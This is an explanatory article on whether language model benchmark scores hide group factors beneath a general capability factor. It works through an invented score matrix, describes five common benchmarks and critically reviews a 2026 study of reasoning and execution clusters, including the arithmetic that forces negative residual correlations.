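# Group factors beneath the general capability factor in language model benchmarks

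## Benchmark scores, the general factor and group factors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that does well on school mathematics usually also does well on programming and law questions, so a single number per model accounts for most of the differences in a large table of scores. The dimension this number measures is called the general factor. A group factor is an additional dimension that only some benchmarks share.

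There is little dispute that the general factor is large, but the group factors are more contested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reported a cluster of hard reasoning tests, a cluster of procedural tests and a broad knowledge test that belonged to neither. How much confidence such clusters deserve depends on the method of analysis, the test questions and the models tested.

### Correlations and components in a small score matrix

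A score matrix has one row per language model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented one, with five models and four tests (scores in percent):

| Model | Word problems | Coding | Competition maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 55 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| W | 65 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| X | 75 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Y | 85 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Z | 95 | 70 | 75 | 45 |

Scores range from 15 to 75 in competition maths but only from 30 to 50 in science, so mathematics would dominate a plain average. Analysts therefore standardize each score by subtracting its column's mean and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores scatter around the mean. In word problems the mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so Model Z's 95 becomes (95 − 75) / 15.8, or 1.26. Its 45 in science becomes 0.63.

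The correlation between two columns is the sum of the products of each model's two standardized scores, divided by the number of models minus one. It lies between −1 and 1. Word problems and coding correlate at 0.9 here, as do competition maths and science. The other four pairs correlate at 0.6 or 0.7. All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardized scores. The first component uses the weights that make the sums vary most across models. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. The second component uses weights that meet the same criteria, but its sums must also be uncorrelated with those of the first. In the invented matrix, the first component, which stands in for the general factor, has a weight of 0.5 on every test. The four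 standardized columns each have a variance of 1, and the first component captures 3.2 of the total of 4, or 80%. The second component has weights of +0.5 on word problems and coding and −0.5 on competition maths and science. It captures 15% of the variance, and a third component captures the remaining 5%.

These weights are the loadings. Some authors multiply them by the square root of the component's variance, which turns a loading into the correlation between the test and the component. On that scale the loadings of 0.5 on the first component become 0.89, so two papers can report different loadings for the same data.

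Model X alone supplies two thirds of the second component's variance, so there is little reason to give the component a general name such as "execution versus reasoning". X is average at word problems and coding but the worst of the five models on the other two tests. Y and Z score exactly zero on the component. With only five models in the data, one unusual model can account for most of a component.

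### What factor analysis adds

Principal components divide up all the variance in the table, whatever its origin. Factor analysis starts from a claim about how the scores arise. In the version with one factor, each standardized score is

*z* = λ*g* + *u*

where *g* is the model's standing on the general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading and *u* is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If *g* has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with *u*, the benchmark's own variance splits into a shared part, λ², and a unique part, 1 − λ². A loading of 0.9 leaves 81% shared and 19% unique. The unique part holds any skill that only this benchmark tests, along with measurement error.

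If *g* is the only thing two benchmarks have in common, the model predicts that their correlation equals the product of their loadings on *g*. A group factor adds a term to the equation for only some benchmarks, and those benchmarks then correlate with each other by more than the product. The excess appears as a positive residual correlation, which is the correlation between two benchmarks after the general factor has been subtracted from both.

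Principal component analysis does not separate shared variance from unique variance. The review *Dimensionality Reduction in Surrogate Modeling* explains that it keeps each test's full variance of 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, while factor analysis first removes the unique part. If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.5 with one another, a one-factor model attributes 50% of the variance to the general factor, but the first principal component captures 60% because it includes some unique variance. Even if the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 20%.

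*Neural and Genetic Bases for Human Ability Traits* explains, for human test data, that principal components analysis assumes the same error variance for every test, while factor analysis lets each test have its own. This flexibility is useful for language models because some benchmarks have fewer than two hundred questions and others more than ten thousand.

### Five benchmarks and what they ask

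Five tests recur in this literature. The broadest is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One describes a patient with low calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. Another asks whether a salesman who ignored a "no salesmen" sign can recover damages after a bomb buried in the driveway injures him. "Knowledge test" is a loose description of MMLU, since one mathematics question asks how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would reach about 90%.

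GSM8K consists of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps to solve (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). In one typical problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half of the people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the model must work out how many are left (fourteen). The individual steps are easy, and the difficulty lies in reading the question properly and carrying the steps through. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once.

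*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 handwritten problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the function, and a computer runs it against an average of 7.7 tests. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

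MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. An easy one asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (seven). A harder one asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of *x*² + 2*x* = *i*. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wanted to test the ability to choose and combine solution strategies, as distinct from "plug-and-chug" calculation. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

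GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the full GPQA set has 448 multiple-choice questions, on which experts in the field score 65% and skilled people from other fields score 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 39% on it.

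The five benchmarks differ in precision. A model that answers about half of GPQA Diamond correctly has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points from the small number of questions alone. On MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions, the standard error is 0.4 points. Faulty questions add further error, and estimates of their number vary. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious mistakes, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K questions invalid, compared with 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU. The two GSM8K estimates presumably apply different standards. Both kinds of error add to a benchmark's unique variance, which can then be mistaken for a distinct skill.

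Most of these tests no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined had high or very high saturation on an index based on the top five models. They name HumanEval as a familiar example of a saturated test. AI Accelerator Institute's *The benchmark gap explained* puts the leading models of early 2026 at 99% on GSM8K, 96% on a 500-problem subset of MATH and above 88% on MMLU. GPQA lasted longer, but Epoch AI's newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated" too. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows the top three models within 0.75 points of one another in September 2026, or about one and a half questions,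 and the company has stopped running the test on new releases.

Saturation weakens correlations between benchmarks because it leaves little variation in scores. If every model scores between 94% and 96% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise and don't correlate with scores on other tests. Including older and weaker models restores the variation, so a saturated test can still show high correlations in a mixed sample, but the results then describe that sample. Analyses of these five benchmarks largely describe models from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 could have a quite different factor structure that these tests cannot detect.

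### From Spearman's *g* to three levels

Psychologists developed these methods by studying people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, for general intelligence. His model had two levels, *g* and the tests. Krakauer notes that in human data the first principal component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

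Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, objected in 1938 that a single factor lumps together abilities worth keeping apart, such as verbal comprehension and skill with numbers. He described test scores with several group factors instead. The two views turned out to be compatible, because Thurstone's factors correlate and one can extract a general factor from those correlations. John Carroll's survey of factor-analytic studies, published in 1993, arranged abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, give the usual examples of the middle level: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned and can apply), processing speed and short-term memory. Group factors in benchmark data would be the counterpart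 of that middle level.

### A summary or a cause

Carroll's hierarchy describes correlations but does not explain them, and more than a century of work on human intelligence has not settled what produces them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that makes people good at all the tests. Sarraf and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of measurement theory. In a reflective model, the general factor causes the test scores, whereas in a formative model it is an index that analysts calculate from the scores, much as they calculate a price index from the prices of goods, and does not cause them.

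The formative reading can't be ruled out, because a general factor can arise without any general ability. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, pointed out that overlap between tests is enough to produce one. Suppose there are a thousand small, independent skills and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 skills each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The resulting correlation matrix looks like one produced by a single ability. A later account, mutualism, proposes instead that separate abilities become correlated by helping one another grow.

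Krakauer lists several additional ways a strong first component could arise in language models, whether or not they have anything that deserves to be called general ability. Models train on overlapping text from the internet, and developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Models are also not a random sample from a population, since each release is meant to beat the last. Early models therefore tend to do badly on every benchmark, and later ones tend to do well. Groups of benchmarks can also have more than one explanation. Two benchmarks may form a group because they require the same skill, but shared training material or similar difficulty could also make their scores correlate.

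### One index or several

Much of the practical interest in group factors comes from ranking models by one number. In the invented matrix, Models Y and Z tie on the first component, but Y is ten points better at coding and Z is fifteen points better at competition maths. A buyer who needs a programming assistant would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the single score. Two or three numbers could describe a model's profile much better than one if such differences follow stable groups, but would add little if the differences are scattered and small.

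Group factors also affect which benchmarks are worth running. A test whose variance comes entirely from the general factor and measurement error is redundant. Adding it helps average out error in what the other tests already measure, but doesn't reveal any new way in which models differ.

Epoch AI recently measured how far benchmarks agree using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with the model's position in the ranking. Ranks suit benchmarks because scores rarely rise in a straight line. They rise slowly, then jump, then flatten near the maximum. Epoch kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common, which left 15 or 17 (it gives both counts), and found a median correlation of 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from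 different categories. One sentence in Epoch's description of its method swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.

The gap of 0.11 is in the direction that group factors would produce, but it is weak evidence because the categories are Epoch's own, one of them is a catch-all, and some of the correlations may rest on as few as five models. The high correlations across categories are more striking, and they are why Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The index's correlations with its component benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. At 0.46, the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how that benchmark ranks the models.

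Epoch also warns that the correlation between two benchmarks depends substantially on the range of models tested. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test, so the measure correlates highly with every benchmark that covers a similar span. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings have much more room to differ. In the invented matrix, word problems and science correlate at 0.6 across the five models, but adding one old model that scores 5% on both raises the correlation to 0.92. Such a model raises the correlation between every pair of tests towards 1, whether or not they belong to the same group, so a wide range of release dates can hide groups as well as exaggerate the general factor.

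## The study that found two clusters and an isolated knowledge test

In a paper dated April 14, 2026, David Krakauer studied how the general factor changed as models improved, so release dates are central to his analysis. Krakauer is president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research institute in New Mexico. He measured how much of the variation between models one factor accounts for, then subtracted that factor to see what was left.

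Krakauer also wanted to know where the general factor comes from. Models could do well on many benchmarks because they share a mechanism, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of them. He calls this a mechanistic general factor. Shared training text or steady progress over time would produce a merely statistical one. To tell the two apart, he checked whether the groups of benchmarks beneath the general factor stayed the same in every period. He would take stable groups as a real division in how models compute, and attribute changing groups to which models happened to be in the sample.

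### Where the scores come from

The score matrix covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Anthropic made 11 of the models, OpenAI 10, Google and DeepMind 9, Meta 5, and DeepSeek and Mistral 2 each. Krakauer reports that 42% of the matrix is filled, although the 246 scores he counts would fill 45% of its 546 cells. MMLU has scores for 30 models, but IFEval, which tests instruction following, has scores for only 4.

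The gaps depend on when a model was released. Early models lack scores on tests that did not yet exist, and developers of later models often stop reporting the older tests. The two clusters come from the only 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA Diamond. Fourteen of these models appeared between March 2023 and September 2024, and at most four appeared later. The clusters therefore mostly describe an earlier generation of models, although the matrix runs to the end of 2025.

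Krakauer took most scores from developers' technical reports and model cards. He consulted the Open LLM Leaderboard, which runs every model under the same conditions, but did not use it as a primary source because its procedures differ from the standard ones. Developers' procedures also vary between models and benchmarks, as in one of his sources, Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU came from 32 written chains of reasoning per question, while GPT-3.5's 70% came from a plain prompt with five example questions. On GSM8K, Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% by majority vote among 32 attempts, and Claude 2 scored 88.0% without any examples. On MATH, Gemini Ultra had four examples and no vote. If Krakauer used these headline figures, Gemini Ultra has an advantage on MMLU and GSM8K that it lacks on MATH, and the difference would look like a specialization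 in a table of scores.

Training is another difference. OpenAI included questions from the MATH and GSM8K training sets in GPT-4's training data, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). These questions made up a tiny fraction of the data, and OpenAI confirmed that the GSM8K test questions were not included. Even so, it advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as something between a measure of general ability and the result of tuning for that benchmark.

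For GPQA Diamond, Krakauer filled gaps with results from Epoch AI, which runs the test itself. Epoch's scores can differ from those that developers report. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, but Epoch measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. Strict marking can also distort a score. Epoch gave one version of Mistral 7B 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required format.

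Such discrepancies do not seem typical. When Epoch AI compared reported and independent GPQA scores for the best available model from each of eight developers, it found no significant difference for any of them. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Changing the prompt and sampling settings moved the score of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, between 74% and 80%, which Epoch AI considers within the noise of a 198-question test. Errors of this size are too small to obscure the general factor, but the group factors account for much less of the variance and are easier to distort.

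### The first and second components

Before any subtraction, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks are positive. Krakauer also found only positive correlations in a wider set of eight benchmarks, where he used any pair with at least five models in common. Those 28 correlations range from 0.42 to 0.96 and average 0.82. The only near-zero correlation he reports is outside that set, at 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

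Krakauer then standardized the scores of the 19 models and extracted the first principal component, which captures 90% of the variance. Its five loadings run from 0.44 to 0.46. Equal loadings would each be 0.45, so the component is practically an average of the five standardized scores. Krakauer rescaled it so that the lowest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the highest scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are at the top.

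Krakauer calls the 90% consistent with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac (2023) found, although the two figures are 24 percentage points apart. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests, and a wider choice of tests leaves more room for scores to diverge.

The second component captures 6.6% of the variance. Its loadings are the first sign of the two clusters:

| Benchmark | Loading on the second component |
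|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.62 |
| HumanEval | +0.34 |
| MMLU | +0.04 |
| MATH | −0.43 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.56 |

A model scores high on this component if it does better on GSM8K and HumanEval than its results on MATH and GPQA would suggest. Krakauer calls the positive end "execution/fluency" and the negative end "reasoning". GSM8K and GPQA together account for 70% of the squared loadings and HumanEval for only 12%, so the component mainly contrasts grade-school arithmetic with graduate-level science. MMLU has almost no weight, which is one of Krakauer's reasons for treating it as separate from both groups.

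### What remains after the subtraction

The next step was to remove the first component from every score. Each model has a score *G* on that component, and each benchmark has a loading *v*. Their product is the standardized score that the component predicts, and subtracting it from the actual score *z* leaves a remainder:

*e* = *z* − *Gv*

A remainder measures how well a model does on one test compared with its own general level. Model X in the invented matrix, for example, scores −1.26 on the first component. Every loading is 0.5, so its predicted score is −0.63 on each test. Its actual scores are 0 on word problems and coding and −1.26 on competition maths and science, which leaves remainders of +0.63 on the first two tests and −0.63 on the other two. X is only average at word problems, but its remainder there is positive because its poor results in competition maths and science lower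 the prediction.

Krakauer correlated these remainders across the 19 models. He calls the results partial correlations, and they are the residual correlations on which his clusters rest. He states eight of the ten values in his text:

| Pair | Residual correlation |
|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | +0.01 |
| MMLU and GPQA Diamond | −0.15 |
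| MMLU and MATH | −0.35 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 |

The missing pairs are MATH with GSM8K and MATH with HumanEval. Krakauer reports that seven of the ten correlations are negative and that the mean of all ten is −0.24. Three of the stated values are positive, so both missing ones must be negative, and they must average a little under −0.57 to give that mean. Every pair that joins a reasoning test to an execution test is therefore negative, while the two pairs within the clusters are clearly positive.

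Krakauer takes this pattern as a sign that the general factor masks groups beneath it. The number of negative residual correlations adds little support, because subtracting a general factor from five tests pushes the average residual correlation towards −0.25 whether or not there are groups. The spread around that average is more informative, because the highest and lowest values differ by almost 1.4 and the values fit a division that makes sense given the tests' content.

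MMLU correlates positively only with GSM8K, and only at 0.01, so Krakauer calls it isolated. He writes that it is "no longer part of this [reasoning] cluster", which suggests that an earlier version of the analysis grouped it with MATH and GPQA. He had since added more GPQA scores. If the earlier version did group them, MMLU's place in the structure changed with a modest amount of new data. MMLU also has the highest loading on the first component, the general factor, and Krakauer attributes its isolation to this.

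### The same tests in two periods

To test whether the groups were stable, Krakauer divided the models by release date into four periods, which he calls epochs. The first runs from February 2019 to February 2023. In the second, from March 2023 to March 2024, developers improved large models mainly by making them bigger. In the third, from April to September 2024, more companies competed at the top. He associates this epoch with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. The fourth begins in September 2024 with reasoning models.

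Only the second and third periods had enough models to compare, with seven models each on the five benchmarks. Krakauer extracted a separate first component for each period because subtracting one calculated from all the models would remove too much in some directions and too little in others.

| Pair | March 2023 to March 2024 | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.92 | +0.13 |
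| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| MATH and HumanEval | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| MMLU and GPQA Diamond | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.48 | −0.54 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.74 | −0.77 |

The reasoning cluster was very tight in the earlier period but had almost disappeared in the later one, when MATH correlated as strongly with HumanEval as with GPQA. The contrast between GSM8K and GPQA hardly changed. The correlation between MMLU and HumanEval, which was −0.64 in the earlier period, also stayed negative.

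Krakauer attributes the collapse of the reasoning cluster to a change in how developers built models. He argues that MATH and GPQA scores rose together in the earlier period because developers all used the same approach, and that mixture-of-experts designs and early tool use then made the scores diverge. He does not test this by comparing models with and without these features. The timing also fits his explanation less well than he suggests, since Mixtral 8x7B, one of the 39 models, was a mixture-of-experts model from the earlier period. With seven models on each side of the comparison, a few unusual ones could have produced the change.

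A second comparison leaves out GPQA, which raises the number of models in the earlier period to eight. Four of the six pairs of tests are negatively correlated in both periods: MMLU with each of the other three tests, and GSM8K with MATH. The correlations of HumanEval with MATH and with GSM8K change sign, and both are weaker than 0.3.

The second of those changes weakens the case for the execution cluster, because GSM8K and HumanEval are its only members. Their remainders correlate positively in both periods when GPQA is in the analysis, but not when it is left out. Removing GPQA changes the first component, which changes every remainder. The execution cluster may therefore reflect little more than the fact that both tests differ from GPQA.

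### The claimed decline of the general factor

The paper's title refers to a fall in the share of variance that the first component captures. On the five benchmarks, that share fell from 92% among the seven models of the earlier period to 77% among the seven of the later one. Without GPQA, it fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% among four models from the last period. Krakauer concludes that the general factor peaked when every laboratory was scaling up similar models and weakened as they began to specialize.

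The fall nearly disappears when Krakauer adds models one at a time in order of release and recalculates the four-benchmark components at each step. The first component's share then peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. He argues that the older models in the sample hide the fall. This is plausible because a wide range of ability raises every correlation.

But the same effect could account for some of the decline. Krakauer rules out release dates as an explanation, arguing that models from a single six-month period show almost no trend over time. The later period lasted six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen, and MATH scores in his data rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year. General progress therefore had more time to widen the differences in overall performance among the earlier models, which would strengthen their first component even if specialization had not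 changed. As further support, Krakauer notes that removing the time trend from all 19 models also gives 77%, but that calculation pools models from every period.

Krakauer's evidence for a new second factor among reasoning models is even weaker. He describes the factor as "depth of search" in MATH and GPQA against "breadth of recall" in MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The evidence comes from four models and four benchmarks, and GPQA was not one of those benchmarks. He says these data cannot confirm a second factor.

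### Foxes inside a hedgehog

Krakauer borrows from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who divided thinkers into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Krakauer believes that language models are foxes, although they look like hedgehogs on a table of raw scores because one number describes them well. Krakauer also believes that models have become more specialized as developers added code training, reasoning and tools.

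This fits a view he already held. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguished capability, which a calculator has plenty of, from intelligence, which they described as doing "more with less". They argued that a gifted mathematician explains many things with a few ideas, whereas developers who train models towards one benchmark after another accumulate separate capabilities. Melanie Mitchell and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, convened the working group on artificial general intelligence that David Krakauer thanks in his 2026 paper. The group met two weeks before the date on the paper. Mitchell said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) that benchmark results often fail to hold up in the real world.

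Krakauer's explanation relies heavily on tools. He argues that once code interpreters and web search take over routine procedures, a model can use its own capacity to generalize across fields of knowledge, so the general factor shifts away from execution. He has long been interested in the idea that intelligence grows by being outsourced, as the Santa Fe Institute's *David Krakauer* page describes. The loadings give mixed support to his argument about tools. When he adds MMLU-Pro as a sixth benchmark, HumanEval loads at only 0.20 on the first component, but just nine models have scores on all six. On four benchmarks, its loading rises to 0.54 in the later period. Krakauer presents this as the start of a separation between coding and knowledge, but a higher loading means that HumanEval had become more closely tied to the general factor. He also points out that these benchmarks were designed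 for models without tools, so any effect of tools on the scores would have to be indirect.

Krakauer gives a two-part answer to his original question. He considers the broad division between reasoning and execution mechanistic, a likely consequence of how transformers compute, because it appears in both periods. He thinks the finer links, such as the one between MATH and GPQA, depend on which models are in the sample. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. A division inside the transformer would persist across both periods, but so would a lasting difference in the tests' difficulty or format, since the tests stayed the same. To trace the division to the transformer, Krakauer would also need models of another design for comparison, and he has none.

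He is open about the size of the sample. Early in the paper he calls rigorous statistical conclusions provisional and says that results should count as descriptive unless he states otherwise. Later he describes the comparison between eight and seven models as "well-powered", a term for studies large enough to detect the effects they look for, but he gives no power calculation. He included a period only if it had at least one more model than there are benchmarks. That is about the minimum for the correlation matrix to carry full information, and meeting it does not show how precise the correlations are. His significance test supports only the first component.

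All the raw correlations are positive, so a model that beats another at competition mathematics usually beats it at grade-school arithmetic too. The negative correlations appear only among the remainders. Krakauer claims that they show models getting better at one thing by getting worse at another, with knowledge trading off against code, and grade-school arithmetic against competition mathematics. But a model's remainder on GSM8K can fall while its GSM8K score rises, if its other scores rise faster.

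## Why removing the general factor produces negative correlations

Subtracting the first component from a small set of positively correlated test scores produces negative correlations between the residuals, whether or not the abilities trade off against one another. This happens because the component is a weighted average of those same scores, and a model can't be above its own average on every test.

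The invented matrix of five models and four tests shows the effect. Each test has a loading of 0.5 on the first component, which has a variance of 3.2, so the component accounts for 3.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the correlation between any two tests. Subtracting 0.8 from each correlation gives a residual covariance. Each test's variance also falls by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, so dividing the residual covariances by 0.2 gives the residual correlations.

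| Pair | Original correlation | Residual covariance | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems and coding | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Competition maths and science | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Word problems and competition maths | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Coding and science | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Word problems and science | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Coding and competition maths | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

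The table appears to have two opposed clusters, like those in Krakauer's data, even though the lowest original correlation is 0.6. A pair's residual correlation is negative here if its original correlation is below 0.8, so a negative residual means only that two tests are less closely related than the general factor would predict.

### Why the remainders must cancel

A model's remainder on each benchmark is *e* = *z* − *Gv*, and its general score *G* is itself the weighted sum Σ*vz*. Multiplying every remainder by the benchmark's loading and adding up the results gives

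Σ*ve* = Σ*vz* − *G*Σ*v*² = *G* − *G* = 0

because the squared loadings add up to one. The weighted remainders of each model therefore cancel, as Model X's did. A model that doubled all its scores would still have remainders that cancel.

The same result holds for the correlation matrix *R*. Let *v* now stand for the whole column of loadings, which is the first eigenvector of *R*, and let λ₁ be the first eigenvalue, the variance of the component. By definition, *Rv* = λ₁*v*. The residual matrix is

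*E* = *R* − λ₁*vv*′

where *vv*′ is the table of products of every pair of loadings. Multiplying *E* by *v* gives

*Ev* = *Rv* − λ₁*v*(*v*′*v*) = λ₁*v* − λ₁*v* = 0

since *v*′*v*, the sum of the squared loadings, is one. Written out for a single benchmark *i*, this becomes

*vᵢEᵢᵢ* + Σ*vⱼEᵢⱼ* = 0

where the sum runs over all the other benchmarks *j*. *Eᵢᵢ* is the variance that benchmark *i* has left after the subtraction. If that variance is above zero and all the loadings are positive, the first term is positive and the sum must be negative. At least one residual covariance *Eᵢⱼ* must then be negative too. Every benchmark with any variance left must therefore have a negative residual correlation with at least one other benchmark.

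The ten residual correlations are not independent, because a model's remainders on four of the five benchmarks determine its remainder on the fifth.

### How far below zero the average falls

With equal loadings, *v* drops out of the last equation and each row of *E* adds up to zero. A benchmark's residual covariances with the other *K* − 1 benchmarks then add up to minus its own residual variance. If all *K* benchmarks have the same residual variance, dividing by it leaves *K* − 1 correlations that add up to −1. Their mean is exactly

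−1/(*K* − 1)

This is −0.33 for four benchmarks, −0.25 for five and −0.03 for forty. It is the lowest average correlation that *K* variables can have, because a lower average would make the variance of the sum of their standardized scores negative. In the table above, the six residual correlations average −0.33, which matches the value for four benchmarks.

When all benchmarks correlate equally, the strength of those correlations doesn't affect the residual correlations. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate at 0.875 and form no groups. Their first component captures 90% of the variance, the same share as in Krakauer's data. Removing it subtracts 0.9 from each correlation and from each benchmark's variance of 1, which leaves a residual covariance of −0.025 and a residual variance of 0.1. All ten residual correlations are then −0.25, and they would be the same if the original correlations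 were 0.5.

If a single general factor explained all the correlations among five benchmarks, removing the first principal component would leave residual correlations averaging about −0.25. Krakauer writes that they should be near zero with random signs, which is wrong. The mean he found is −0.24. He does not compare it with −0.25, but his nearly equal loadings justify the comparison. The −0.25 baseline is only approximate for his data because the residual variances implied by those loadings are less equal, ranging from roughly 0.05 to 0.13.

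His count of seven negative values out of ten is also unremarkable. The ten values have a standard deviation of a little under 0.5. If values with that spread followed a bell curve centred on −0.25, about seven in ten would be negative.

Against a baseline of −0.25 rather than zero, his two positive correlations are more surprising and his negative ones less so. The residual correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, −0.80, is 0.55 below the baseline, while the one between MATH and GPQA, +0.59, is 0.84 above it. The loadings imply that the original correlation between GSM8K and GPQA was about 0.77, which is high by most standards. It turned negative because a pair in this data set needs an original correlation of roughly 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the two loadings, to keep a positive residual.

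### The clusters and the second component are one finding

The loadings of Krakauer's second component and his residual correlations show the same pattern. Subtracting the first component leaves the other four, whose variances are 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The second component therefore accounts for about two thirds of the remaining variance.

The second component's contribution to a residual covariance is 0.35 multiplied by the two benchmarks' loadings on it. The product is positive if the loadings have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. GSM8K and HumanEval have positive loadings, while MATH and GPQA have negative ones. The signs of the loadings alone correctly predict nine of the ten signs in the residual table. The exception is MMLU with HumanEval, where the second component predicts a value just above zero but the actual correlation is −0.40. MMLU's loading is only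 0.04, so the minor components determine most of its residual correlations.

If all benchmarks load positively on the first component, the second must have both positive and negative loadings, because the two components are uncorrelated only if the products of their loadings add up to zero across the benchmarks. This is true even of data without any groups, where noise determines which benchmark gets which sign. Among any three benchmarks with nonzero loadings on the second component, at least two must share a sign. If that component dominates what is left after removing the first, those two will also have a positive residual correlation, so an analyst is almost certain to find a cluster.

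The arithmetic explains the negative signs, but it does not determine which benchmarks end up together. There are 15 ways to divide five benchmarks into two pairs with one left over. Krakauer found one that makes sense, but some of the others would have too. GSM8K and MATH, both mathematics tests, would have been a natural pair, but their residual correlation is negative. The division does not follow subject matter, and this still needs an explanation.

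### Ipsative scores

Psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago in personality and interest questionnaires. Raymond Cattell used the term "ipsative" for scores that compare one of a person's results with their others. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, defined them as scores with the same total for everyone. Subtracting each person's average from their scores makes the scores ipsative, because everyone's total is then zero.

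Krakauer did almost this, since his nearly equal loadings make the first component close to a plain average. Clemans proved that if standardized tests are all uncorrelated, or all equally correlated, this centring makes every correlation between them exactly −1/(*K* − 1). He also compared centring with subtracting the first centroid, which approximates the first principal component. The two leave identical residual matrices if every test's correlations with the whole set add up to the same total.

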